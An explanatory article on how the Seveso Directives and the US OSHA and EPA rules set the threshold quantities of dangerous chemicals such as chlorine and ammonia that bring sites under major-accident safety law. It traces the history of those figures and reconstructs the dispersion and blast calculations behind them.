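# Threshold quantities of dangerous substances in the Seveso, OSHA process safety and EPA risk management rules

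## Threshold quantities and the three rules that use them

A threshold quantity is the amount of a dangerous substance that brings a site under a safety law. Refineries, fertilizer depots, waterworks and refrigerated warehouses keep substances that could kill people if they escaped or caught fire. European and US law require sites that hold a listed amount or more to run a major-accident safety program, which includes a written analysis of what could go wrong and a plan for emergencies. For most sites, the amount held determines whether the program is compulsory, so a laboratory with one small cylinder of chlorine does not have to run one.

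Three sets of rules use threshold quantities. The oldest is the European Union's series of Seveso Directives, named after the Italian town contaminated in 1976 by a cloud containing dioxin from a chemical plant. The other two are American rules, the Process Safety Management standard (PSM) of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, and the Risk Management Program (RMP) of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Seveso Directives call their threshold quantities "qualifying quantities" and give them in metric tonnes, while the American rules use pounds.

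Before any study of the site, an operator compares the most it holds of a substance with the threshold in the list. The state of the tanks, the skill of the staff and the distance to the nearest house do not affect the comparison. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the text of the PSM standard, then requires an employer who reaches a threshold to have a team with engineering and operating experience analyze the hazards of the process, and to have the analysis updated at least every five years. The standard does not require this analysis of an employer just below the threshold. The amount held therefore serves as a stand-in for how bad an accident could be before anyone has worked that out.

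### What the quantity stands in for

Safety engineers define a hazard as something that can cause harm, while risk also includes how likely that harm is. Twenty tonnes of chlorine is the same hazard in a corroding tank as in a sound one, but the risk is greater in the corroding tank. A threshold quantity measures only hazard, and only part of it, since the threshold is the same in a desert as beside a school. Under EPA's rule, the presence of people nearby affects how strict a covered site's duties are, but not whether the site is covered.

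The harm that a given amount of a poisonous gas could do depends mainly on its toxicity and vapor pressure. Toxicologists often express toxicity as an LC50 ("lethal concentration, 50 percent"), the concentration in air that kills half of a group of test animals over a stated time, so a lower LC50 means a more toxic substance. Vapor pressure is the pressure of a substance's vapor when it is in balance with the liquid at a given temperature. The higher a spilled liquid's vapor pressure, the faster it evaporates. Chlorine and ammonia boil at about −34 °C and −33 °C, so operators can keep them liquid only by pressurizing or cooling them, and a ruptured tank releases much of its contents into the air within minutes. EPA's grounds for adding poisonous substances to its list include toxicity, vapor pressure, physical state, production volume and accident history.

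Flammable substances do damage by heat and blast. Blast overpressure is the amount by which the pressure in a blast wave exceeds normal air pressure. About 1 pound per square inch (7 kilopascals) breaks windows, and about 5 pounds per square inch (34 kilopascals) wrecks ordinary houses. The main concern at sites with large stocks of flammable gas is a vapor cloud explosion, in which gas leaks without igniting, mixes with air as it drifts, then meets a spark and burns fast enough to drive a blast wave. EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1999), an edition of the RMP rule, counts wounds from flying glass and debris in such an explosion among the injuries that matter.

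The case for using quantity is that more of a substance generally means a larger cloud or a stronger blast. But the same amount of the same liquid can be far more dangerous in one state than in another. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III and now in force, makes some allowance for this. For a flammable liquid in the directive's Category 2 or 3, the threshold for the lower of two classes of site is 5,000 tonnes in ordinary storage. The threshold drops to 50 tonnes if high pressure or temperature in the process may create a major-accident hazard, and to 10 tonnes, a 500-fold reduction from ordinary storage, if the operator keeps the liquid above its boiling point.

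A rule can set threshold quantities for named chemicals or for hazard categories, which cover every chemical with a defined dangerous property. Seveso III does both, with 48 named entries and 21 hazard categories. Where a substance falls under both, the named entry prevails, and its threshold can be higher or lower than the category's. The threshold for flammable gases in general is 10 tonnes, but it is 50 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas and 5 tonnes for hydrogen. OSHA names more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals and adds one broad category, flammable gases and liquids, with a threshold of 10,000 lb. EPA names every substance it covers.

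### The three regimes

The Seveso Directives protect people and the environment, on and off the site. EU member states must write a directive into national law, and they had until 1 June 2015 to do so for Seveso III. The operator counts quantities across the establishment, which is the whole area under its control, and must use the largest quantity that is present or likely to be present at any one time. Every hazard category and most named substances have two qualifying quantities. Reaching the smaller puts an establishment in the lower tier, and reaching the larger puts it in the upper tier, where the duties are heavier. Six named substances, including arsenic trioxide, have only an upper-tier quantity. The European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) counted 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states in 2022, up from 10,836 in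 the same countries in 2018. About 43% were upper tier, and 34% of the total were in Germany. Power generation, supply and distribution made up 15% of establishments, more than chemical works, while fuel storage made up 11% and wholesale and retail 9%.

OSHA's PSM standard protects workers from catastrophic releases, which it defines as major uncontrolled emissions, fires or explosions that present serious danger to employees in the workplace. Congress ordered the standard in section 304 of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and OSHA issued it in 1992 under its ordinary powers over workplace safety. The standard applies when a single process contains at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical. A process is any use, storage, manufacture, handling or on-site movement of such a chemical. Vessels connected by pipes count as one process, as do separate vessels located so that one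 release could involve both. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2023), a notice about the standard's paperwork requirements, put the number of covered sites at 9,049, down from an earlier 9,787. It estimated the paperwork at 2,325,294 hours, or about 257 hours per site.

The RMP protects people outside the site. EPA defines "the public" as everyone except the site's own employees and contractors. The legal basis is section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990. EPA issued the list of substances and quantities in 1994 and the safety duties in 1996. EPA uses the same definition of a process as OSHA but a slightly different trigger. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the rule, restates that it applies to a site with *more than* a threshold quantity in a process, so a site holding exactly the listed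 amount is not covered. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on that proposal, about 11,500 facilities fall under the program, including farm-supply distributors, water and wastewater plants, food and beverage manufacturers and oil refineries. The proposal would remove or soften many of the duties that EPA added in 2024, but it would not change any threshold quantity.

Adding the American figures together would overstate the number of sites, because the two lists share many substances and one site can fall under both rules. Section 112(r) contains a general duty clause, which requires operators to run their sites safely whatever quantity they hold. The RMP rule states that its list and quantities do not limit that duty.

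### Chlorine and ammonia under the three rules

Chlorine disinfects water and is a raw material for plastics and many other chemicals. Anhydrous ammonia, which is ammonia without water, is a fertilizer and an industrial refrigerant. All three regimes list both substances by name. The table gives each quantity in the law's original units and in kilograms.

| Substance | OSHA (PSM) | EPA (RMP) | Seveso lower tier | Seveso upper tier |
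|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1,500 lb (680 kg) | 2,500 lb (1,134 kg) | 10 tonnes (10,000 kg) | 25 tonnes (25,000 kg) |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 lb (4,536 kg) | 10,000 lb (4,536 kg) | 50 tonnes (50,000 kg) | 200 tonnes (200,000 kg) |

US suppliers ship some chlorine in steel cylinders that hold 2,000 lb (907 kg). Suppose a factory keeps full cylinders close enough together that one accident could involve them all. In the United States, the first cylinder brings the factory under OSHA's standard, and the second brings it under EPA's rule as well. In the European Union, the factory could keep eleven cylinders without falling under the Seveso rules, provided it held nothing else that counted toward the threshold. A twelfth would make it a lower-tier establishment, and a twenty-eighth would make it an upper-tier one.

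Seveso's lower-tier quantity for chlorine is almost 15 times OSHA's and almost 9 times EPA's. For ammonia, it is 11 times both. Seveso's upper-tier quantities are 37 times OSHA's for chlorine and 44 times OSHA's for ammonia.

The different units of counting do not fully explain the gap between the thresholds. A whole establishment usually holds more than any one process inside it, so a rule that counts the establishment might reasonably start from a larger number. The difference can even reverse the outcome. A large works with 600 kg of chlorine in each of 17 widely separated buildings has 10,200 kg in all, which is enough for Seveso's lower tier, yet no single process there reaches either American threshold. In the factory with the cylinders, however, the whole stock is one process in one establishment, so all three rules count the same kilograms and the thresholds still differ by just as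 much.

The rules protect different people, but this does not obviously explain the gap either. OSHA's rule protects workers, who are closest to a leak, and this might explain why its threshold for chlorine is the lowest of the three. But OSHA and EPA set the same threshold for ammonia, even though EPA's rule protects people outside the site.

The ratio between the Seveso and OSHA thresholds varies by substance. Seveso's lower-tier quantity is 33 times OSHA's for sulfur trioxide and about twice OSHA's for ethylene oxide. The thresholds are close for methyl isocyanate, which killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. OSHA's is 250 lb (113 kg), and Seveso III has a single quantity of 150 kg, which puts a site straight into the upper tier.

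Substances also rank differently on the two lists. OSHA sets the same threshold of 1,500 lb (680 kg) for chlorine, bromine and hydrogen sulfide. Seveso III sets lower-tier quantities of 10 tonnes for chlorine, 20 for bromine and 5 for hydrogen sulfide, so it takes four times as much bromine as hydrogen sulfide to reach the lower tier. OSHA's appendix describes its entries as chemicals with "a potential for a catastrophic event at or above the threshold quantity". But OSHA's chlorine threshold is about one-fifteenth of the Seveso quantity, so the two can't both mark the amount at which chlorine becomes capable of causing a catastrophe.

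## How Europe set its quantities, 1974–1996

British officials drew up a list of threshold quantities in 1972, before the accidents at Flixborough and Seveso led to laws requiring such lists. The Department of the Environment sent local planning authorities a circular that gave amounts for a number of dangerous substances and told them to consult the Factory Inspectorate, then the workplace safety regulator, about developments involving a site that held more. The officials conceded that the list had called for "some arbitrary assumption", because Britain had so little experience of major accidents. Marshall (1982), in *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards*, objected that the officials had given planners no way of finding out which sites held the substances.

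### Flixborough, Seveso and the first lists

In 1974 a vapor cloud exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, in eastern England. Williams (1992), in *Major Hazards*, traces the accident to a badly designed plant modification that failed and released several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, at high pressure and temperature. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, injured 36 outside it and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories. In response, the new Health and Safety Commission appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards to study "the safety and siting of major industrial ...", according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1975).

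The committee defined a major hazard by a list of named substances with two quantities for each. A site that reached the lower quantity would have to notify the regulator, and one that reached the higher quantity, ten times as large, would have to survey its hazards and show that it could deal with them. Marshall shows seven toxic substances on both British lists, and for each the committee's lower quantity is exactly two-fifths of the 1972 one. This suggests that the committee scaled down the older list rather than working out each quantity afresh. Its lower quantity for chlorine, 10 tonnes, is still the lower-tier quantity in Seveso III.

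The table lists, in tonnes, Marshall's figures for six of these substances and the quantities that the European Communities adopted in 1982 and 1996.

| Substance | 1972 circular | Committee: notify | Committee: survey | 1982 directive, processes | 1996 directive, lower / upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 5 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.3 / 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 25 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 10 / 25 |
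| Hydrogen cyanide | 50 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 5 / 20 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 50 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 50 / 200 |
| Bromine | 100 | 40 | 400 | 500 | 20 / 100 |
| Ammonia | 250 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 / 200 |

The accident that prompted the rest of Europe to act happened on 10 July 1976, when a runaway reaction caused a reactor to vent at Seveso, near Milan. The cloud carried between 0.5 and 3 kg of dioxin, an extremely toxic and persistent contaminant. Nobody died, but 733 people had to leave their homes for a long period, farmers lost about 80,000 poultry to slaughter, and the accident cost about £70 million in total.

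Seveso was an awkward founding case for rules based on the quantities a site holds. As Wilson pointed out in *Flixborough versus Seveso* (1980), the normal process made hardly any dioxin, and the large amount came from an unwanted side reaction. An inventory taken on the morning of the accident would therefore have missed it.

### The 1982 directive

The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012) attributes the first Seveso Directive to pressure from the European Parliament and to the Commission's wish for comparable procedures in every member state when Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were planning their own laws. Governments agreed on the outline within a year. They spent another 18 months on a duty to inform neighboring countries, which France resisted because it feared the duty might later extend to nuclear power stations.

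British officials took part from the start, and a minister stressed in an answer recorded in Hansard (1978) that the directive needed to be compatible with the Advisory Committee's recommendations. The directive's structure resembles the committee's, but the numbers match only loosely. Of the eight toxic substances that Marshall compares, three have the same quantity in the committee's survey list and in the directive. The directive's quantity is a tenth of the committee's for hydrogen cyanide and five times the committee's for sulfur dioxide.

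The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982) lists 178 entries for industrial processes, with quantities from 1 kg to 50,000 tonnes. An operator whose process involved the listed amount had to send the authorities a description of the plant, its possible accidents and its emergency plans. A second, much shorter list covered separate storage. For this duty, the chlorine threshold was 50 tonnes in a process and 200 tonnes in storage.

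Williams, an official of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, records that the negotiators used the quantities to limit the directive's scope and avoid overstretching scarce resources. Accidents with serious off-site effects could therefore happen at sites below the thresholds. If this account is right, the quantities in the 1982 list partly reflected how many sites the authorities could handle.

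Marshall, who ran safety services at the University of Bradford, thought the figures for bulk gases made "approximate common sense". Past chlorine accidents had killed about three people for every 10 tonnes spilled, so the 50-tonne threshold for chlorine implied about 15 deaths, one or two of them among the public. But he objected to the figures for highly toxic substances. A poison kills many people only if something carries it to them, which Marshall called "dispersive energy". A gas liquefied under pressure has a lot of it, because the gas bursts out and spreads by itself, while a solid has almost none. Yet the directive set 100 to 500 kg for arsenic oxides, which are solids and less toxic than chlorine. When a scrubber burst at Manfredonia in Italy in 1976 and scattered about 10 tonnes of them, nobody died, and doctors found 30 slight cases of poisoning among 200 people they examined.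 The directive set 1 kg for mustard gas, implying that it was 50,000 times as dangerous as chlorine, although it had killed far fewer people per tonne than chlorine in the First World War.

Marshall proposed keeping the named quantities for common gases and replacing the long list of poisons with one rule, but the Council kept the list. The rule would have covered only pressurized systems that could release more than a set number of lethal doses, typically 100 million. Marshall measured these doses in LD50s. An LD50 is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, here scaled to an animal weighing 1 kg.

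### Changes after Bhopal and the Sandoz fire

In 1987 the Council amended the directive in response to the methyl isocyanate leak at Bhopal. It cut the process quantity for methyl isocyanate from 1 tonne to 150 kg, for phosgene from 20 tonnes to 750 kg, and for chlorine from 50 tonnes to 25 tonnes. The cut for phosgene, which had played no part in the Bhopal deaths, was far deeper than the cut for methyl isocyanate.

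The next amendment followed a fire in November 1986 at a Sandoz chemical company warehouse in Basel, which polluted the Rhine. The directive had been weak on storage, and the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 November 1988 amending Directive 82/501/EEC* (1988) extended and strengthened the storage list. After these two amendments, the list included quantities for whole categories of toxic substances, including 5 and 20 tonnes for "very toxic" substances and 10 and 200 tonnes for "toxic" ones.

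### Two attempts to calculate the quantities

The 1982 directive required the Council to review its lists by January 1986, and the Commission paid for two studies of how to set the threshold quantities. Wood (2009) describes both in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*. The first, by Marshall (1985), defined a threshold as "the mass of substance that must be present" for it to acquire major-accident potential, and combined records of past accidents with measures of each hazard's severity. The second, by Bello, Moraes de Amorim and Galatola (1989), calculated the consequences of a release first and then checked the results against past accidents.

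In a 1980 paper from Britain's Harwell laboratory, for example, Wilson estimated what quantity of each substance could make an area of one square kilometer unsafe. For flammable gases, he drew on past accidents, in which clouds of ordinary hydrocarbon vapor had exploded in the open only when they contained at least about 5 tonnes. Between 6 and 20 tonnes of most liquefied hydrocarbons would produce such a cloud, so Wilson suggested a threshold of 10 tonnes. Explosives also have an observable minimum. Ammonium nitrate had exploded only in amounts above roughly 250 to 500 tonnes, and only when an impurity was present and a detonator or outside heat set it off.

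Toxic gases have no such floor, because a smaller release harms people over a smaller area. Wilson had to choose a concentration that counted as safe, and took twice the limit for occasional 15-minute exposures at work. The quantity also depended on which accident Wilson chose. For chlorine, it was 10 tonnes for a puncture above the liquid level, but perhaps 2 tonnes for the complete collapse of the tank. The weather, the wind direction and the number of people nearby add uncertainty. According to Marshall's 1982 paper, chlorine killed about 30 people per tonne in the surprise gas attack at Ypres in 1915, about a hundred times the rate in industrial accidents.

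Bello and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They wrote that the critical mass of a toxic substance depended on the scenario as well as the substance, including the roughness of the ground and any obstacles. Harm also varies with the length and route of exposure. One could run such a model for chlorine in a given town, but a hazard category needs one threshold quantity for hundreds of poisons across Europe. Wood concludes that the quantities for flammable and explosive categories more or less come from Marshall's recommendations, while both methods for toxic substances suited the analysis of single chemicals.

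### From named substances to hazard categories

In 1988 the Commission and national authorities began a full review of the directive. Britain had pressed for one, arguing that the lists were too long and complex and that thresholds should, wherever possible, represent an "equivalence of harm". The review led to Seveso II, *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), which relied mainly on hazard categories and kept a short list of named substances as exceptions. The Commission expected to cut the named entries from 178 to about 37.

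Dozens of entries on the old list, including mustard gas, matched none of the installations that national authorities had reported up to 1990, according to Smeder's *Seveso Directive Annex III substances in the Seveso II Directive*. Chlorine matched 240 and flammable gases 748. The list also went out of date, because adding a substance took new legislation. Under the new system, the directive covered a substance as soon as the EU classified it for labeling as, for example, toxic or explosive. Wood also credits the new system with no longer exempting dangerous chemicals that had a clean accident record, and with moving disputes over a substance to classification experts, away from the question of which sites the result would burden.

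Tying thresholds to label classes has a drawback, because officials designed the classes for many purposes, including consumer protection. When the EU reclassified chromium trioxide from toxic to very toxic in 2004, the lower-tier threshold dropped from 50 tonnes to 5. Some in the industry argued that this would bring electroplating works that were not major hazards under the rules. Wood notes that even if they were right, only new legislation could have changed the result.

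Categories also led to large changes in the quantities. The upper-tier quantity for mustard gas rose from 1 kg in the old process list to 20 tonnes, and the quantity for parathion, an insecticide with 29 reported installations, rose from 100 kg to 20 tonnes. These increases addressed much of Marshall's complaint about the highly toxic entries. But arsenic trioxide stayed at 100 kg, and the recorded reason is that member states were concerned about it.

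The Council also dropped the distinction between processes and storage. Smeder explains in *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive*, a companion report on the named substances, that the same quantity is supposed to have the same accident potential wherever it is. Smeder also warns that the thresholds "do not necessarily correspond to the lowest amount" that could cause a major accident. This was a retreat from Marshall's 1985 definition of the threshold as exactly that amount.

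### Reasons for the exceptions

Smeder worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The second report gives a reason for each named substance. The table shows some of these reasons, as Wood summarizes them, with the lower-tier and upper-tier quantities in tonnes.

| Substance | Quantity under its category | Quantity in Seveso II | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 50 / 200 | 10 / 25 | Accident history |
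| Hydrogen | 10 / 50 | 5 / 50 | Accident history |
| Methyl isocyanate | 5 / 20 | 0.15 (upper tier only) | Accident history (Bhopal) |
| Phosgene | 5 / 20 | 0.3 / 0.75 | Unique properties, political |
| Ethylene oxide | 10 / 50 | 5 / 50 | Political |
| Methanol | 50 / 200 | 500 / 5,000 | Pragmatic |
| Natural gas | 10 / 50 | 50 / 200 | Pragmatic |
| Formaldehyde (90% or more) | 50 / 200 | 5 / 50 | Carried over from the first directive |

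Chlorine had been involved in 11% of the accidents in the Commission's database up to 1993, and Smeder cites this record along with its wide use. The Council took chlorine's 10 tonnes from the old storage list and its 25 tonnes from the process list as amended after Bhopal, and did not calculate either figure from the accidents. Bromine's label class, "very toxic", was more severe than chlorine's and would have given it thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes. Experts judged bromine less likely than chlorine to cause a major accident, and settled on 20 and 100 tonnes to bring it more into line with chlorine.

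For liquefied petroleum gas, the fuel sold as propane and butane, the Commission proposed 50 and 200 tonnes instead of its category's 10 and 50 "in order not to include too many sites". Sites that used other liquefied gases would then have faced stricter rules than their competitors, so the Council gave all extremely flammable liquefied gases the higher quantities. The new directive raised the quantity for arsenic pentoxide from 500 kg, which covered 124 installations, to 1 and 2 tonnes after complaints that too many installations would be covered.

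Accident history is evidence about danger, even if it does not yield a particular number. The "pragmatic" and "political" reasons concern who should bear the cost of regulation, and they changed some quantities more than the evidence about danger did. Methanol's thresholds, for example, rose tenfold in the lower tier and 25-fold in the upper.

### Pentane and the boiling-point line

Seveso II classed a liquid as extremely flammable if it boiled at 35 °C or below and had a flash point (the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite) under 0 °C. Other liquids with a flash point under 21 °C were classed as highly flammable. Pentane, which European industry makes in large volumes, is on the boundary between the two classes because it boils at 35 or 36 °C, depending on its form and on the test. Its official class was extremely flammable, but Wood found safety data sheets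 that assumed a boiling point of 36 °C and classed it as highly flammable.

Suppose a site stores 60 tonnes of pentane and no other dangerous substance. If the pentane boils at 35 °C, the site is an upper-tier establishment, because the upper-tier quantity for extremely flammable liquids is 50 tonnes. If it boils at 36 °C, the site falls outside the directive, because even the lower-tier quantity is then 5,000 tonnes.

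The lower-tier quantity jumps from 10 tonnes to 5,000, a factor of 500, and the upper-tier quantity from 50 tonnes to 50,000, a factor of 1,000. Wood gives the jump as 50 tonnes to 5,000, a factor of 100, but this compares an upper-tier quantity with a lower-tier one. The extra degree of boiling point matters only in cool storage, since the directive treated any flammable liquid kept above its boiling point as extremely flammable. Wood accepts that no scientific argument could move pentane across the boundary, but defends such cut-offs as necessary for practical reasons.

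### Wood's verdict on the toxic categories

Wood writes that "there is no clear explanation for the threshold quantities" for the toxic categories. Wood thinks they most likely came from cautious expert judgment about typical minimum quantities for a number of important poisons, perhaps influenced by accident history or the size of the smallest containers. Smeder's tables show that the 5 and 20 tonnes for very toxic substances, and the upper figure of 200 tonnes for toxic ones, were already in the storage list of the old directive. The Council raised only the lower figure for toxic substances, from 10 tonnes to 50. The tables do not show why the original figures were chosen. Wood found little further work on the models after 1989, and when the EU revised the explosives categories after the 2000 fireworks disaster at Enschede, it relied mostly on expert judgment.

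Wood, who worked at the Commission's own Major Accident Hazards Bureau, nevertheless defends the system because the categories apply the same test to every industry and country, regardless of an industry's influence, and the named list can correct the worst misfits. Wood also observes that hardly anyone had challenged the toxic thresholds, apart from those for a few specific substances. This is weak evidence that they are right, because an operator has a reason to complain about a quantity that is too low, but nobody may notice one that is too high until there is an accident.

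Wood's main argument is that, as a precaution, an imperfect boundary is better than ignoring sites that may be highly dangerous. The law is similarly cautious, since a member state may extend the rules to sites below the quantities but may not exempt a site above them. The only concession allowed authorities to shorten the safety report of an upper-tier site whose substance could not cause a major accident, and they had granted it 12 times by 2009.

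## How OSHA set its quantities, 1990–1992

OSHA used the Seveso Directive to help choose which chemicals to list, but it did not copy the European quantities. For toxic and reactive chemicals, it assumed a standard accident and calculated how much of each substance would do a set amount of harm at a set distance. For flammable liquids and gases, it adapted a single figure from industry guidelines.

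### From Bhopal to the Clean Air Act

After the Bhopal leak, OSHA investigated American producers and users of methyl isocyanate and concluded that its standards dealt with daily exposure to chemicals and did little to prevent large, sudden releases. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that accompanied the final standard, also covers a release at Institute, West Virginia, in August 1985, which injured 135 people. In October 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical complex near Houston killed 24 people, by OSHA's count, and injured 132.

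OSHA proposed a standard in July 1990. Four months later, in the Clean Air Act Amendments, Congress ordered it to issue one within a year. The standard had to include 14 specified safety duties and a list of toxic, flammable, highly reactive and explosive substances, but Congress left the threshold quantities to OSHA. After two hearings and almost 4,000 pages of testimony, OSHA issued the standard in February 1992, three months late.

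### Nine lists behind Appendix A

OSHA's list of toxic and reactive chemicals is Appendix A of the standard. OSHA compiled it from nine sources:

- the lists in New Jersey's and Delaware's laws on catastrophic chemical releases
- a World Bank manual on assessing industrial hazards
- EPA's list of extremely hazardous substances, which it had drawn up for emergency planning
- the first Seveso Directive and a British guide to the regulations that put it into effect
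- guidelines from the American Petroleum Institute, the National Fire Protection Association and Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group

Every chemical in Appendix A was on at least one of these lists, and most of the toxic ones were on a majority of them. OSHA chose the reactive chemicals that had one of the fire protection association's two highest reactivity ratings, which are given to substances that can detonate or decompose explosively.

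Some commenters wanted OSHA to adopt EPA's whole list of more than 300 substances, and a shipbuilders' association asked the two agencies to publish a single list. OSHA refused because it did not think every substance on EPA's list could cause a catastrophe for workers.

The nine sources also differed in their quantities, so OSHA calculated its own, using an approach similar to one Delaware had adopted in 1989.

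### Reactive chemicals: a blast at 100 meters

For a reactive chemical, the threshold is the mass that would produce a blast overpressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch (about 16 kilopascals) on a surface facing the explosion from 100 meters away. This is the pressure that ruptures an eardrum, according to the Delaware Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control's *Accidental Release Prevention Regulation*, the later version of the state's rule.

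Delaware's regulation gives the formula D = K × W^(1/3) for such blasts, where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of TNT in pounds, and K is 24 for an overpressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch. Doubling the distance therefore takes eight times as much explosive. At 100 meters (328 feet), W is (328 ÷ 24)³, or about 2,550 lb, and Delaware lists TNT at 2,600 lb. Weaker explosives need more mass for the same blast, so Delaware lists ammonium perchlorate, a rocket propellant ingredient, at 6,900 lb.

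Most of OSHA's thresholds for reactive chemicals equal Delaware's figures rounded up to the next multiple of 2,500 lb. Nitromethane rises from 2,300 to 2,500 lb, cumene hydroperoxide from 4,400 to 5,000, ammonium perchlorate from 6,900 to 7,500 and diethylzinc from 7,700 to 10,000. A few do not follow this pattern, such as perchloric acid, which has a threshold of 12,000 lb in Delaware and 5,000 lb under OSHA's rule.

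OSHA set no threshold quantity for making explosives or fireworks. Manufacturers must follow the standard whatever amount they handle.

### Toxic chemicals: a plume lasting one hour

For toxic chemicals, OSHA used a Gaussian plume model, a standard method for estimating how a gas thins out as the wind carries it. The model assumes that the concentration is highest along the center line of the plume and falls away to the sides and upward in the shape of a bell curve. For a steady release at ground level, the concentration on the ground along the center line is

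C = Q ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)

Here C is the concentration, Q is the mass released per second and u is the wind speed. The terms σy and σz are the plume's sideways and vertical spread at the chosen distance. They depend on how strongly the air mixes, which meteorologists grade from A (very turbulent) to F (very stable).

OSHA assumed a wind of 4.3 meters per second, neutral atmospheric stability (class D) and the faster spreading that buildings cause in urban areas. It also assumed a steady release lasting an hour, in which all of the chemical escaped as gas or vapor, the cloud was neither heavier nor lighter than air, and nothing at the plant contained the release.

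The model needs a distance and a concentration to give a threshold. OSHA's notice specifies neither for toxic chemicals, so a reconstruction has to take both from Delaware, whose quantities apply at 100 meters. Delaware's *Extremely Hazardous Substances Risk Management Act* ranks poisons by the lowest concentration reported to kill or permanently disable a person within an hour, and uses 10 parts per million (ppm) where there are no data. To estimate how far a release could reach, Delaware's regulation uses the American Industrial Hygiene Association's ERPG-3 values as its first choice. An ERPG-3 ("emergency response planning guideline") is the highest concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without life-threatening effects. For chlorine it is 20 ppm.

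The calculation for chlorine then has four steps:

1. At 25 °C, 20 ppm of chlorine is 0.058 grams per cubic meter.
2. A widely used set of urban coefficients for class D air gives spreads of 15.7 meters sideways and 13.8 meters vertically at a distance of 100 meters.
3. Multiplying π × 4.3 × 15.7 × 13.8 gives about 2,920 cubic meters per second, the effective flow of air that dilutes the gas. At 0.058 grams per cubic meter, the release rate is about 170 grams per second.
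4. Over 3,600 seconds this comes to about 610 kg, or 1,350 lb.

Delaware lists chlorine at 1,300 lb, and OSHA adopted 1,500 lb. The close match suggests that the reconstruction is right but does not prove that OSHA used 20 ppm, because the Delaware regulation cites a 1997 edition of the ERPG-3 values.

Running the same calculation backward gives the concentration at 100 meters that each OSHA threshold implies. The table compares some of OSHA's thresholds with those in Delaware's later regulation.

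| Substance | Delaware (lb) | OSHA (lb) | Concentration implied by OSHA's figure (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 900 | 1,000 | 53 |
| Chlorine | 1,300 | 1,500 | 22 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 80 | 250 | 4.6 |
| Hydrogen sulfide | 3,100 | 1,500 | 46 |
| Methyl bromide | 17,000 | 2,500 | 28 |

OSHA wrote that its thresholds were equal to or somewhat higher than Delaware's for the "vast majority" of toxic chemicals because it had rounded up. The first three rows fit that description, but the last three do not. Delaware has revised its regulation since 1989, so newer toxicity data may account for some of the differences.

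OSHA also set a minimum threshold of 100 lb, which it applied to 20 substances. Delaware's thresholds for the same 20 range from 10 to 150 lb. Delaware's threshold is 15 lb for the nerve agent sarin and 90 lb for phosgene, while OSHA's is 100 lb for both. OSHA justified the rounding as a simplification and added that its other standards covered smaller amounts of toxic materials.

### How far the assumptions move the result

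The chlorine threshold depends heavily on the chosen distance and weather. If OSHA had protected people 200 meters away instead of 100, the same calculation would have given about 5,200 lb. On a night with a wind of 1.5 meters per second and very stable air, it would have given about 175 lb. OSHA used Delaware's average weather, a wind of 4.3 meters per second and class D air, for the whole country.

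Other assumptions made the thresholds too high for some substances and too low for others. If 1,350 lb of chlorine escaped from a ruptured tank in ten minutes instead of an hour, the concentration at 100 meters would be about 120 ppm, although people would breathe it for a shorter time. Chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so a real cloud stays closer to the ground than the model predicts. But for a liquid that evaporates slowly, OSHA's assumption that all of it escapes as vapor overstates the danger.

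The calculation also helps explain the gap between the American and European thresholds. Under OSHA's assumptions, Seveso's lower-tier quantity of 10 tonnes of chlorine would produce 20 ppm at about 430 meters. A European regulator could have reached 10 tonnes with the same model by choosing a longer distance, but the Council took the figure from an older list.

### Flammables: 10,000 pounds or 5 tons of vapor

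The standard covers any process with 10,000 lb or more of flammable liquid or gas, apart from some exemptions for fuels and storage tanks. The figure comes from the American Petroleum Institute's and ORC's guidelines, which covered plants that could release 5 US tons (10,000 lb) of flammable vapor. The guidelines counted only what could escape as vapor, not the whole amount in the process. The institute's version applied where more than 5 tons could escape "over a matter of minutes", judged by credible failure scenarios.

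Five tons had some basis in accident records. According to the institute's guideline, vapor clouds had exploded after releases as small as 1 ton, but most explosions had followed releases of more than 5 tons. Wilson had reported a similar minimum, about 5 tonnes, in 1980.

OSHA objected to the scenarios because the amount of vapor depends on temperature, pressure and release rate. The same substance could be covered in one plant and exempt in another, and inspectors would have to check each employer's assumptions. OSHA instead assumed that all 10,000 lb could turn to vapor.

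The institute replied that this was wrong for crude oil, since only a small part of a crude oil spill vaporizes at once. It proposed counting only the part that would vaporize under worst-case conditions, which engineers can estimate with a routine calculation. If a tenth of a liquid would vaporize, the standard would apply at 100,000 lb instead of 10,000. The institute conceded that it could accept a simple inventory figure.

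OSHA kept its version, arguing that "worst-case conditions" was another undefined term and that the guideline did not directly address fires. The point about fires is a good reason to count liquid that does not vaporize at once, because it can still burn. But it does not support the 5-ton figure, because the evidence for that figure came from explosions and OSHA did no equivalent calculation for fires.

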